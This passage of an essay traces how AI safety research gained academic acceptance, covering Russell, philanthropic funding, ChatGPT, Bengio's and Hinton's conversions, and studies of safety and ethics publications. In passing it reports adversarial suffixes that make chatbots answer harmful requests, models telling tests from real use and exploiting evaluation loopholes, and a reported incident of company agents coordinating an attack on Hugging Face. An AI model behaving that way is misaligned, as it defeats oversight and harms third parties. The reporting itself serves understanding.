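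"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was much easier for a doctoral student in machine learning to act on than Bostrom's book. It suggested experiments, many of which would run on software she already had, and she could cite Google researchers when her supervisor asked whether the topic was serious. She didn't have to form an opinion about superintelligence or build on Russell's work, since the paper mentions his group's assistance game only as one of several ways to avoid side effects.

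The companies were not a separate cause from the funders, though. Amodei had been a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and had sat on the panel that reviewed the 2015 grants. He argued for eleven proposals to reach the second round, ten did, and four of those won money. Two of his co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico, and both were on the list of grantees. The best-known company paper on safety was therefore tied, through half its authors, to the programme that Musk had paid for. But these three were also capable machine learning researchers whom referees had no reason to dismiss, so the paper could equally be evidence that insiders mattered, though not that the insider at Berkeley did.

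### Larger sums, and a public programme

Open Philanthropy's later spending far exceeds the 2015 grants. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months, according to Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*. The offer included start-up packages for academics, according to *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP $40M Available*. New professors use these packages to set up a laboratory, so the money directly affects whether a department can afford to hire someone in the field.

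The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026. These estimates, in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, are based on public information and cover all the organisation's safety grants, inside and outside universities. They show that the field has a very rich patron, but not how much of the money goes to professors. For comparison, Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that concentrates on academic research, gave about $10 million for safety in 2025.

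Public money would be better evidence of acceptance, because a government agency has to justify its choices to people who do not share a donor's worries. The main American example is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme, but it was partly privately funded. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, equal to a quarter of the $20 million the agency planned to award over the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years.

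The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023) offered up to $800,000 for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million for larger ones. Applicants had to define safety for a whole system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and say how they would test it. The agency's list of dangerous behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is what Russell's coffee robot does. The agency refused proposals that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy. That rule would have excluded some of the relabelled work that bothered Open Philanthropy after 2015, though the agency may have come up with the rule independently.

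In October 2023 NSF announced the first 11 awards, worth $10.9 million. Harvard researchers planned to seek mathematical assurances about generative AI, and a team from UCLA and Illinois planned to check systems that generate sequences. Most of the other projects concerned self-driving cars, robots, power grids or reinforcement learning. None of the summaries describes a machine that is uncertain what people want. The last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the programme. With a private donor's help, the country's main funder of academic computer science had run a safety programme, but for only two rounds.

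Britain has a newer and broader scheme, the Alignment Project, led by the government's AI Security Institute. According to the institute, the project has made 60 grants, and total support has reached £27 million. Its partners include Canadian and Australian government bodies, charities and AI companies, and OpenAI alone is giving £5.6 million. By the time the project began in July 2025, language models had given governments and companies their own reasons to fund such work, so it is hard to give the network of 2015 much credit for it.

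### A community with its own institutions

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, examines how the network recruits and persuades. It uses the concept of an epistemic culture, roughly the habits and institutions by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. The paper traces three ideas that brought several communities together: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. It also describes how the combined community develops and spreads its ideas through career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

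Forecasts, career advice and forums would plausibly reinforce one another. A forecast that powerful AI is near makes a safety career look urgent to a graduate, an adviser directs her towards one, and a forum gives her readers before any journal would. Ahmed argued in the abstract of a talk at Princeton CITP that the community's members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, so the community will continue to have a say in debates about AI.

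The account by Ahmed and colleagues supports the view that outsiders built a field, but it is weaker evidence that they caused universities to accept it. The study set out to describe one community in depth and left out parallel ones, such as researchers who work on present-day harms. Without a comparison, we can't tell how much the network influenced a department's decision to hire a safety researcher. Of the mechanisms the study describes, only research papers have to pass academic review, while forums, forecasts and prizes can flourish without any professors taking part.

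Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. If so, some of the funding may even have slowed academic acceptance by giving talented people somewhere else to work. A student with an offer from a well-funded non-profit has less reason to spend six years on a doctorate and persuade a committee to accept safety research.

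### Whether the money needed Russell

People from several projects have credited their own work with starting this change. Wallach and colleagues wrote that the Hastings Center workshops played "a seminal role" in bringing about a worldwide network on AI safety and ethics. A few pages later they called the workshops' contribution to the growing understanding of the issues "impossible to measure". The second statement is safer. The workshops were hardly an independent cause, because the Future of Life Institute funded them with a $180,000 grant, Russell and Selman helped run them, and the same few people and the same money appear in almost every origin story from these years.

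Defenders of Russell reply that none of this money could have done much without credible academics to receive it. The largest gift, $10 million from Musk, came after academics had expressed support, and his own account supports Russell's defenders. He said he was giving the money because leading AI researchers were calling safety important and he agreed with them. Wallach and colleagues say he promised it during the Puerto Rico meeting. If so, the agreement of the people there persuaded him, since most of the signatures came later.

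Russell could also reach funders that the network could not. A programme director at the NSF contacted him, partly because of the open letter that the Future of Life Institute had organised, and Russell argued that one of the agency's calls for proposals should include language like that of the 2015 grant competition. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him might have somewhat more influence over public research agencies than it had expected. But the institute's letter had helped bring about the contact, so the credit is again hard to divide.

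The reply shows that the network needed professors, but how much it needed Russell depends on the task. The meeting, and the letter and 37 grants of 2015, would probably have happened without him, because Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and Rossi were all willing and were at least as prominent in the field's societies. Running a centre and training students in the subject for a decade was a much bigger commitment, and in 2016 the funder knew of nobody else as senior who was as focused on the problem. Without Russell, the centre would probably have come later or had a less eminent director.

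The network also put off some researchers, a drawback its supporters tend to leave out. According to Wallach and colleagues, many AI researchers were unhappy that fear of a speculative superintelligence had launched the new interest in safety. They thought such speculation frightened the public, and asked why the field could not study basic safety without it. Bostrom's book and Musk's warnings gave these researchers reasons to keep away, so if they did come to accept safety research, something else must have persuaded them.

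## The view that language models were the main cause

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. People who give language models the main credit think ChatGPT led academic computer scientists to accept safety research, which years of books, letters and grants had not done. Computer scientists could put off forming an opinion about superintelligence, but they could hardly ignore a program that wrote fluent prose and invented references, especially once their students began handing in its work.

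Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, in which a panel of experts reviews the field every five years, shows a change in expert opinion between 2021 and 2026. According to the World Economic Forum (2021), the 2021 panel considered worries about superintelligent machines premature and was more concerned about incompetent machines than brilliant ones. In November 2026 a new panel concluded that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", according to Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. By 2021 Russell had been campaigning for seven years and *Human Compatible* had been out for two, so the first panel had had plenty of time to hear his arguments.

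The comparison is imperfect. The 2026 panel included Norvig, Russell's co-author (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*), and a different group might have put things differently. The risks now emerging also need not involve superintelligence. But the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, said that since 2021 powerful general-purpose AI had gone from speculation to everyday reality, which is roughly the explanation this view offers.

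### A system to experiment on

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, recalled why he and his colleagues used to leave safety to others. They expected human-level AI to be decades or centuries away and probably quite unlike current systems, so designing safety mechanisms for it seemed difficult. This objection was sensible, but it lost much of its force after ChatGPT, because the systems that might one day need controlling now looked a lot like the ones people were already using.

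Language models made a large practical difference to doctoral students. In 2018, a student studying loss of control could prove theorems about idealised robots or run small simulated worlds, but a referee could always doubt that her results applied to anything real. In 2023 she could test a commercial product that millions of people used, or download a smaller model and examine its internals, and any misbehaviour she observed was itself a finding.

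A student could also compare her results with other people's. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues explained how to compute strings of near-gibberish that, when added to a harmful request, often made a chatbot answer it. They computed the strings on open models and found that many also worked on commercial ones, including ChatGPT. Because they published their list of harmful requests, any student could test a new attack or defence on the same list and report whether the chatbot complied more or less often. Benchmarks like this suit conference reviewing well, but they also encourage researchers to choose problems that can be scored.

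Some of the older worries became measurable too. Bostrom had warned in 2014 that a machine might behave well while it was weak and change its behaviour later. In the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Anyone who tests models has to deal with this, whether or not they agree with Bostrom.

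Companies that sold chatbots had commercial reasons to hire people who could make chatbots refuse dangerous requests and follow instructions reliably. Supervisors who weren't worried about catastrophe could now recommend safety research as a route to a good job. It is less clear how much this helped universities, since graduates who join companies don't teach courses. But the number of safety papers jumped between 2023 and 2024, about when work begun after ChatGPT's release would have started to appear.

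### Bengio and Hinton change their minds

The best evidence for this view is Bengio's account of his own change of mind, because he encountered Russell's argument and the language models several years apart. He read *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019, and it made him more aware that losing control of superhuman AI might threaten humanity. He understood the argument intellectually but still believed AI research was on a good course. He was glad that some people studied safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

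Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly better at reasoning, and he suspected that OpenAI had changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and now put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed a letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4 and started to read more about AI safety.

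So Bengio, the field's most prominent convert, had already encountered Russell's book-length argument and had not changed what he worked on. He was writing in August 2023, when ChatGPT was fresh in his mind and the book was four years old, so he may have underrated its effect. Still, he had little reason to play down a colleague's influence, and he describes the sequence of events in some detail.

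Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. TheMilSource's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?* (2023) includes his remark that he had thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away or more. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* gives his reasons. Hinton had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than brains. But models like GPT-4 held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, with far fewer connections, and whatever one copy learned could be shared with all the others at once. He feared that such systems would soon work out that gaining control helps with almost any other goal. Bostrom had already made that argument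 in 2014, but GPT-4 changed Hinton's estimate of how soon it would matter.

Hinton and Bengio then made safety research more acceptable, as Russell's admirers say he had done, and they reached a larger audience. By 2023 most AI researchers worked on neural networks, which Hinton and Bengio had helped to invent, while Russell had made his name in the older study of rational agents. The insider argument may therefore be right that researchers needed to hear the warning from one of their own, but wrong that this person was Russell.

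### The extinction statement and the government institutes

On 30 May 2023 Hinton and Bengio were the first two names under a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Far more had signed the 2015 open letter, but it would have been hard for anyone who dismissed the worry entirely to sign the 2023 statement.

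The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) credits Russell and Norvig with the standard AI textbook and names other signatories who wrote the standard textbooks on deep learning and reinforcement learning. Eric Horvitz, who in 2009 had reported the AAAI panel's scepticism about this kind of fear, also signed the center's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement was partly field-building, since that is part of the center's declared mission, and the center wanted to make such concerns easier to voice. But the center could hardly have collected these signatures two years earlier, when Bengio still thought the problem was far in the future.

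Andrew Ng was not persuaded. He responded in *Existential Risk?* that he really respected some of the scientists who had signed but did not understand the fear. He knew the technology well, having worked with Russell on inverse reinforcement learning and just taught a course with OpenAI on programming with ChatGPT.

Governments acted within months. Around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models, and the United States announced a similar body. Neither would have had many such models to test three years earlier. These institutes employ researchers and sometimes fund academics, as Britain's does through the Alignment Project. They are weaker evidence of academic acceptance than professorships, because a government can close an institute much faster than a university can remove a tenured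 professor.

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a scientific assessment of advanced AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio. The latest full edition came out in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues say over 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the advisory panel. The lead writers were Stephen Clare, who is independent, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, a French research institute. Of the 24 people in the writing group, 11 list a university affiliation, and most of the others come from think tanks and non-profits.

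The report's 24 senior advisers include Russell, Hinton, Dietterich and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI. The report has a section on loss of control next to one on ordinary unreliability. But a professor can advise an official report without changing anything in their own department, so the list of names mostly shows that researchers are no longer embarrassed to be associated with the subject.

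### "Rogue AI" in 2026

Dietterich, a senior academic, had taken one of the 2015 safety grants, so he was never hostile to the research. But in a July 2023 conversation published by the news site AIhub (2023), he agreed with critics that talk of existential threats was "a distraction and a diversion". He was more worried about deepfakes, hacking and scams, and admitted he was stunned that he had not foreseen them. The recent public statements reminded him of politicians' fundraising letters, since the organisations behind the statements depended on donors who feared existential threats. He thought that Hinton and Bengio were sincere but that others might be exploiting them.

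In July 2026 OpenAI's internal agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). When AIhub (2026) asked a group of academics that November whether "rogue" was a fair word for such agents, Dietterich answered that they should be considered rogue AI "in some sense". He pointed out that old computer viruses still survive on machines that nobody has retired, and said that AI systems could build similar things that persist forever. He wanted every agent to have a cryptographic identity so that people could identify it and shut it down. He also argued from decades of experience with safety-critical systems that no automation is safe without a human organisation to monitor it.

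Dietterich still did not agree with the extinction statement in 2026. AIhub had asked him a different question, and his answer was consistent with his earlier one. By then, loss of control had occurred in a specific incident with an identifiable victim, so an engineer could treat it as a fault and try to fix it. His remedies, identities and monitoring, come from security and safety engineering, with no obvious influence from assistance games.

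Other participants disliked the word "rogue". Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen thought companies were using it to escape blame. She compared them to someone who brings an untrainable dog to a playground on a weak leash and, when it bites a child, protests that the dog is wild. Hadi Hosseini of Penn State also blamed the company, for poor design and testing. When Slavkovik complained that nobody was holding the companies to account, Dietterich added that nobody was taking them to court "yet". According to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026), the state had sued OpenAI over 80 loss-of-control incidents ten days before AIhub published the conversation. The academics disagreed about whom or what to call rogue, but Slavkovik, Hosseini and Dietterich did not treat the failure as science fiction.

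At Stanford the same attack prompted scientific curiosity as well as alarm. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* reports a September 2026 discussion where the computer scientist Diyi Yang said that researchers already knew of models that exploit shortcuts to meet an objective, but that she was struck by the scale, with hundreds of agents working together over an extended period. Surya Ganguli, an applied physicist, thought that groups of interacting models could have properties no single model has, and that the science of them was only beginning. Researchers like Ganguli are good evidence for the view that language models were the main cause, because the behaviour interests them as scientists whether or not they accept arguments about human preferences.

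### What was ready when the models arrived

Defenders of the earlier work reply that seeing a startling new system isn't enough to know how to study it. By 2023 some researchers, including Berkeley graduates at the AI companies, had spent years on the problem and had terms for what was going wrong. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) already gave a history of research on preventing AI catastrophes, though people who work on a subject are inclined to call it a discipline.

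Bengio's essay also supports the reply. In it, he thanked David Krueger and Sören Mindermann, who both worked on safety before ChatGPT. Mindermann had co-written a 2018 paper that extended the Berkeley group's *Inverse Reward Design*, and he later became Bengio's scientific adviser on the *International AI Safety Report*. Krueger published *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) in Fortune four months before the attack on Hugging Face. Bengio ended the essay by urging the field to discuss "what if we succeed?", a question Russell had been asking since the first edition of his textbook.

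Safety researchers had helped to make ChatGPT. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people which of two short clips of a simulated robot they preferred. They fitted a reward *r* so that the predicted chance of someone choosing clip A over clip B was e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)), and then trained the robot to earn that reward. For example, if A's reward is higher by 1, the predicted chance of someone choosing A is about 73%. The robot learned a backflip, which is very hard to specify in code, from fewer than a thousand comparisons. OpenAI later used the same method to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Like inverse reinforcement learning, the method infers a goal from what people do. But the system then usually optimises the inferred reward as if it were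 correct, as in the standard model, and doesn't keep the lasting uncertainty that Russell wanted.

So even if ChatGPT made safety research acceptable, safety research had some part in making ChatGPT. This is only weak evidence of Russell's influence, because Christiano and Amodei belonged at least as much to the funders' network as to his. It also doesn't explain the timing, since the people, the terms and the preference-learning method all existed in 2021, when the Stanford panel still thought the worry premature. Earlier safety work more plausibly affected how quickly academics could respond and what they looked for first. Even there, other research mattered too. Zou and colleagues' attack descends from a decade of research on fooling image classifiers, and security researchers would surely have tried to break chatbots even if no one had written about alignment.

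## The view that universities accepted a narrower or different kind of safety

People who hold the fourth view agree that universities accepted something called AI safety, but deny that it was what Russell had asked for. They start from cases like that of researchers who break chatbots. These researchers now publish their results as AI safety, though many of them would have done the same work under another name.

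Two groups of critics take this view for different reasons. One holds that safety was always part of engineering and machine learning, so the beneficial AI agenda was mostly a new name for work that departments already accepted. The other, mostly AI ethics researchers, thinks the change was real and harmful. These researchers study the harms AI causes people and groups now, through discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions, and argue that the rise of safety research drew attention away from them.

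### Safety as ordinary engineering

The first group's best evidence is a literature review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large indexes of academic papers for work on AI or machine learning that also used a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They had found 2,666 papers when they ended the search on 1 November 2023, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading them, they kept 383. To be included, a paper had to be mainly about AI, be motivated partly by the need for safe AI, and be useful beyond one narrow application.

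Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers trained on wrongly labelled examples. The next largest dealt with poor monitoring, including the problem that nobody can see why a neural network decided as it did, followed by badly specified requirements. The smallest group contained papers on machines that rewrite their own code or resist correction, along with the few that discuss existential risk directly. When they mapped which terms occurred together, they found four clusters: safe reinforcement learning, the reliability of classifiers, attacks on neural networks, and human and social concerns such as trust.

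They concluded that it is a mistake to equate AI safety with preventing existential catastrophe. In their view, the field continues the work that made aircraft and nuclear plants safer, and equating the two drives away researchers who care about safety but don't expect extinction. They still want research on existential risk to continue. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) answered the objection that today's fixes will not work on a superintelligence by pointing out that early aircraft inspections grew into strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. This is a good answer if people survive the failures and can learn from them, but people who fear losing control of AI worry that no one will survive the first serious one.

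The review gives less support to the claim that safety is only a new name for older work. Statisticians were studying robustness to outliers long before anyone worried about aligning AI, so a search for "robust" was bound to find many papers on it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out the online forums and most of the preprints where researchers discuss extinction. But safety was a stated motive in all 383 papers, and some of the researchers had presumably worked on noisy data for years before they mentioned safety. Open Philanthropy had worried about this kind of relabelling after the 2015 grants.

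Three of the 11 papers from which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh followed citations are Russell's: the 2000 paper with Ng, the assistance game paper and the 2015 research agenda. Someone who accepted the renaming argument would hardly expect to find him there. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh noticed that early work on simulated agents mostly addressed technical problems in reinforcement learning, while recent work explicitly tries to match a machine's rewards to human goals. Researchers in that part of the field had given old methods a new purpose, much as Russell had wanted.

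Some safety engineers would also deny that robustness research belongs to their tradition. In system safety, a field associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson, safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators, managers and rules. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, criticized AI safety researchers for concentrating on the machine's technical parts. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies the same criticism to the *International AI Safety Report*. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that many accidents happen when every part works as intended, so improving a part does not necessarily make the system safe.

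A classifier that stays accurate on blurred X-rays is a better classifier, but whether a hospital can safely rely on it depends on who checks the results and what happens when they are wrong. If the system safety critics are right, departments had long accepted robustness research as good machine learning, but not as safety engineering. Renaming it safety research would then have changed what people thought the work was for, even where the work itself stayed the same.

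### The quarrel over present harms

Ethics researchers' complaints reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most advanced AI systems. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from people already working on AI's risks to society, who thought the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) pointed out that the big companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. In a post that OODA Loop republished, the linguist Emily Bender objected to calling the dispute a "schism", which she thought was ahistorical because a schism requires two groups that were once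 one.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the main complaint the distraction argument. The argument is that talent, money and attention are limited, so whatever goes to unlikely catastrophes can't help the people AI is harming today, many of whom are already marginalised. They also describe a complaint from the other side, the scoping argument, that engineers cannot easily turn a demand for justice or inclusivity into a change to a model. Because the distraction argument is a claim about quantities, it should be possible to check part of it.

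### Ten conferences from 2020 to 2025

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) was the most detailed attempt to examine this view. It drew its argument from Sylvia Wynter, a theorist in Black studies, who held that the modern West treats one kind of person, white and bourgeois, as if he represented all of humanity. Silva and Oduro suspected that AI safety does something similar, counting harm to some people as catastrophe and harm to Black people as mere bias. They stated in advance which results would contradict this hypothesis.

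They analysed 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences: four in machine learning, three in language processing and three in ethics. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A related model then rechecked the ethics and safety candidates, discarded those that raised the concern only in passing, and recorded the methods, evidence and harms in the rest. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

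The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), and their share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. The two kinds of paper also differed greatly in what evidence they used and whom they mentioned.

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
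| Rely on automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analyse the inside of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Include a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Of the 254 papers in either class that focused on race, Silva and Oduro found only three that described the harm in the language of safety. Some of the others had found that toxicity filters and alignment training, which are supposed to make models safer, harm speakers of African American English. The researchers who found these harms presented them as ethics problems, although a safety measure that harms people would seem to be a safety problem.

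Silva and Oduro were surprised by how little the safety papers had to do with catastrophe. Almost three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Scheming, control, dangerous capabilities and biological weapons together accounted for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Research on extinction therefore did not displace research on present harms at these conferences, even if safety research as a whole did.

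### What the definition builds into the result

Silva and Oduro call their definitions their main design decision. They defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. This definition came from AI companies' safety frameworks and the field's research agendas, one of which Russell co-wrote. They defined ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, and they normally counted social bias in language models as ethics.

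These definitions guaranteed that ethics papers would mention harm to people more often. Silva and Oduro also didn't count catastrophic risk by itself as harm to people, so they could have recorded a paper on preventing human extinction as mentioning no such harm. The gap between 11% and 78% is therefore much less meaningful than it looks. The figures on evidence are more convincing, because safety research, as defined, can still include interviewing users or auditing a product. Silva and Oduro also recognized that their definitions partly guaranteed that research on race would count as ethics, so they separately checked what vocabulary each abstract used for racial harm.

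Part of safety's growth also comes from the scope rules, which put attacks on narrow vision models under reliability and attacks on language models under safety. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2024 would have moved from reliability to safety while using much the same skills. The rise from 0.5% to 6.4% is therefore partly a result of researchers of every kind switching to language models.

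A broader definition can greatly change which papers count as safety research. Roytburg and Miller counted robustness and verification as safety. Silva and Oduro's model classified only 27% of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety the same way, and put most of the others under reliability or general machine learning. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a deliberately broad definition that includes even undesired bias, so it would count a paper on racial bias in a chatbot as safety, while Silva and Oduro would count it as ethics.

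So the two groups of critics are mostly counting different papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found many papers on noisy data, and Silva and Oduro excluded most work of that kind. The earlier review also stopped in November 2023, just before the steep rise. Peer-reviewed safety research may well have been mainly old engineering until then and mainly work on language models afterwards.

The classification seems good enough to show the trend. A second model, from another family, agreed with the first on 98% of first-stage decisions to keep or drop a paper, though the two agreed less on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper. Silva and Oduro read only titles and abstracts, so they missed anything that appeared only later in the text.

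Neither group's figures suggest that the conferences adopted Russell's programme. Silva and Oduro have no separate category for assistance games. The category that includes value learning contains 132 papers, 6% of the safety total, and nearly all of them concern how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. The mathematical theory of ideal agents fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 (six of 34) to 0.6% in 2025 (about eight of 1,282). Its share fell because thousands of other people entered the field to work on other topics, while the number of theory papers changed little.

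### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics. A safety researcher could reach 16.9% of ethics researchers within five co-author links, compared with 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels had been assigned at random.

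That is a real gap, but some of their other claims are too strong. They call the links between the two sides fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from how researchers collaborate in general. About half of the authors with two or more papers had also used keywords from both lists, which is hard to reconcile with two communities closed off from each other.

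AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom argue with each other in print. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify how 3,555 papers treated the other field, and checked a sample themselves. About 95% didn't engage with it substantially. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's framing outright, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely to do so as safety papers.

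Money may explain some of the difference in methods. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17, most of whom they had recruited through the new association for both fields. Technical researchers valued studies of people less than social scientists did, and worked across disciplines less often. But all the groups wanted to do more such studies than they did, and mainly blamed a lack of time and funding. One interviewee had abandoned a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. A cost difference that large can lead a field to 94% automated metrics even if its researchers think studying people is important.

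A doctoral student described their adviser to Bo and colleagues as caring only about benchmarks and reaching human-level AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A student worried about losing control of AI might have said the same in 2014.

### Whether ethics lost ground

The simplest reply to the distraction argument is that ethics held its share of papers while the ten conferences nearly tripled in size, so the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Conferences that expand this fast don't have to reject an ethics paper to make room for a safety paper. Ethics researchers also didn't retreat to their own venues, since the proportion of ethics papers published there fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25.

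Critics can answer that ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025 at the machine learning and language conferences, where most AI researchers publish. A more serious problem is that a steady share doesn't show how ethics research would have fared without safety research. Language models gave ethics researchers much new material too, so one might have expected their field to boom as well. Perhaps safety research drew away the students and money that ethics needed to grow, or perhaps ethics research is just slower because it more often involves studying people. The paper counts are consistent with either explanation. They also have no bearing on Lazar and Nelson's complaint, which was about companies.

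Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read dramatic warnings about the future remained highly concerned about present problems. This is reassuring about the public, but it may not apply to funders and hiring committees, who have to divide a fixed budget.

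### Present harms in Russell's programme

Defenders of Russell add that the second group of critics is wrong to target him, because his programme also covers present harms. Half of the 2015 research agenda was about short-term problems, including inequality and legal liability. In a news report that Ethical Psychology reposted, he called for researchers to be trained to keep racial bias out of AI and for a worldwide ban on machines that impersonate people. In a podcast for the World Economic Forum, he complained that language models are "not in the business of truth". Roytburg and Miller drew some of their ethics keywords from sources that included a paper on AI regulation he had co-written.

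This shows that Russell cares about such harms, which few critics would deny. It is less clear whether his central idea helps with them. Silva and Oduro mention a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Suppose a hospital replaced it with a machine that started out properly uncertain about what the managers wanted and then learned it perfectly. The patients might be no better off, because the machine would serve the managers. The original assistance game has only one human for the machine to serve, and much of ethics research is about people affected by systems that serve someone else.

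Russell has acknowledged that conflicts between people's preferences complicate the idea, and others are working on the same problem. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the most striking overlap between safety and ethics research was in how to learn human values and preferences, including by inverse reinforcement learning. The two sides also disagree most directly in this area. More than a third of the 32 confrontational papers dealt with learning or modelling rewards, and some questioned whether the values of people who disagree can be combined into a single target for a machine.

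## How new research fields gain acceptance, and what each view predicts

People who disagree about Russell's influence often mean different things by it. Someone who says that the beneficial AI agenda caused universities to accept safety research could be making any of three claims about a world without the agenda:

- acceptance would not have come at all;
- acceptance would have come later;
- acceptance would have come in a different form, with other topics, methods or people.

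### Never, later or different

Suppose a famous engineer starts a campaign in 2000 for universities to study corrosion in bridges, and by 2005 most engineering departments have hired a specialist. In 2012 a large bridge collapses, and the outcry would have led those departments to hire specialists by 2014 even without her campaign. Her campaign therefore brought acceptance forward by nine years.

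How important she looks depends on which year we compare. In 2010 the departments have specialists only because of her, but by 2020 they would have them either way. She may still have changed what the specialists do. If she persuaded the early ones to work on sensors instead of paint, and they trained the next generation, the field could be using more sensors in 2020 than it otherwise would.

ChatGPT is the obvious candidate for the event that, like a bridge collapse, makes a field take safety seriously. If it would have made safety research respectable by 2025 without Russell, acceptance today doesn't depend on him, but he could still have brought it forward by several years. Most of his defenders need to show only that he did that. To show that acceptance would never have come without him, they would have to argue that Bostrom's book, Open Philanthropy's money and GPT-4 together would not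 have been enough, which is very hard to believe. The claim that he also shaped the form of the research needs separate evidence, because he could have made the subject respectable years early without other researchers taking up his approach.

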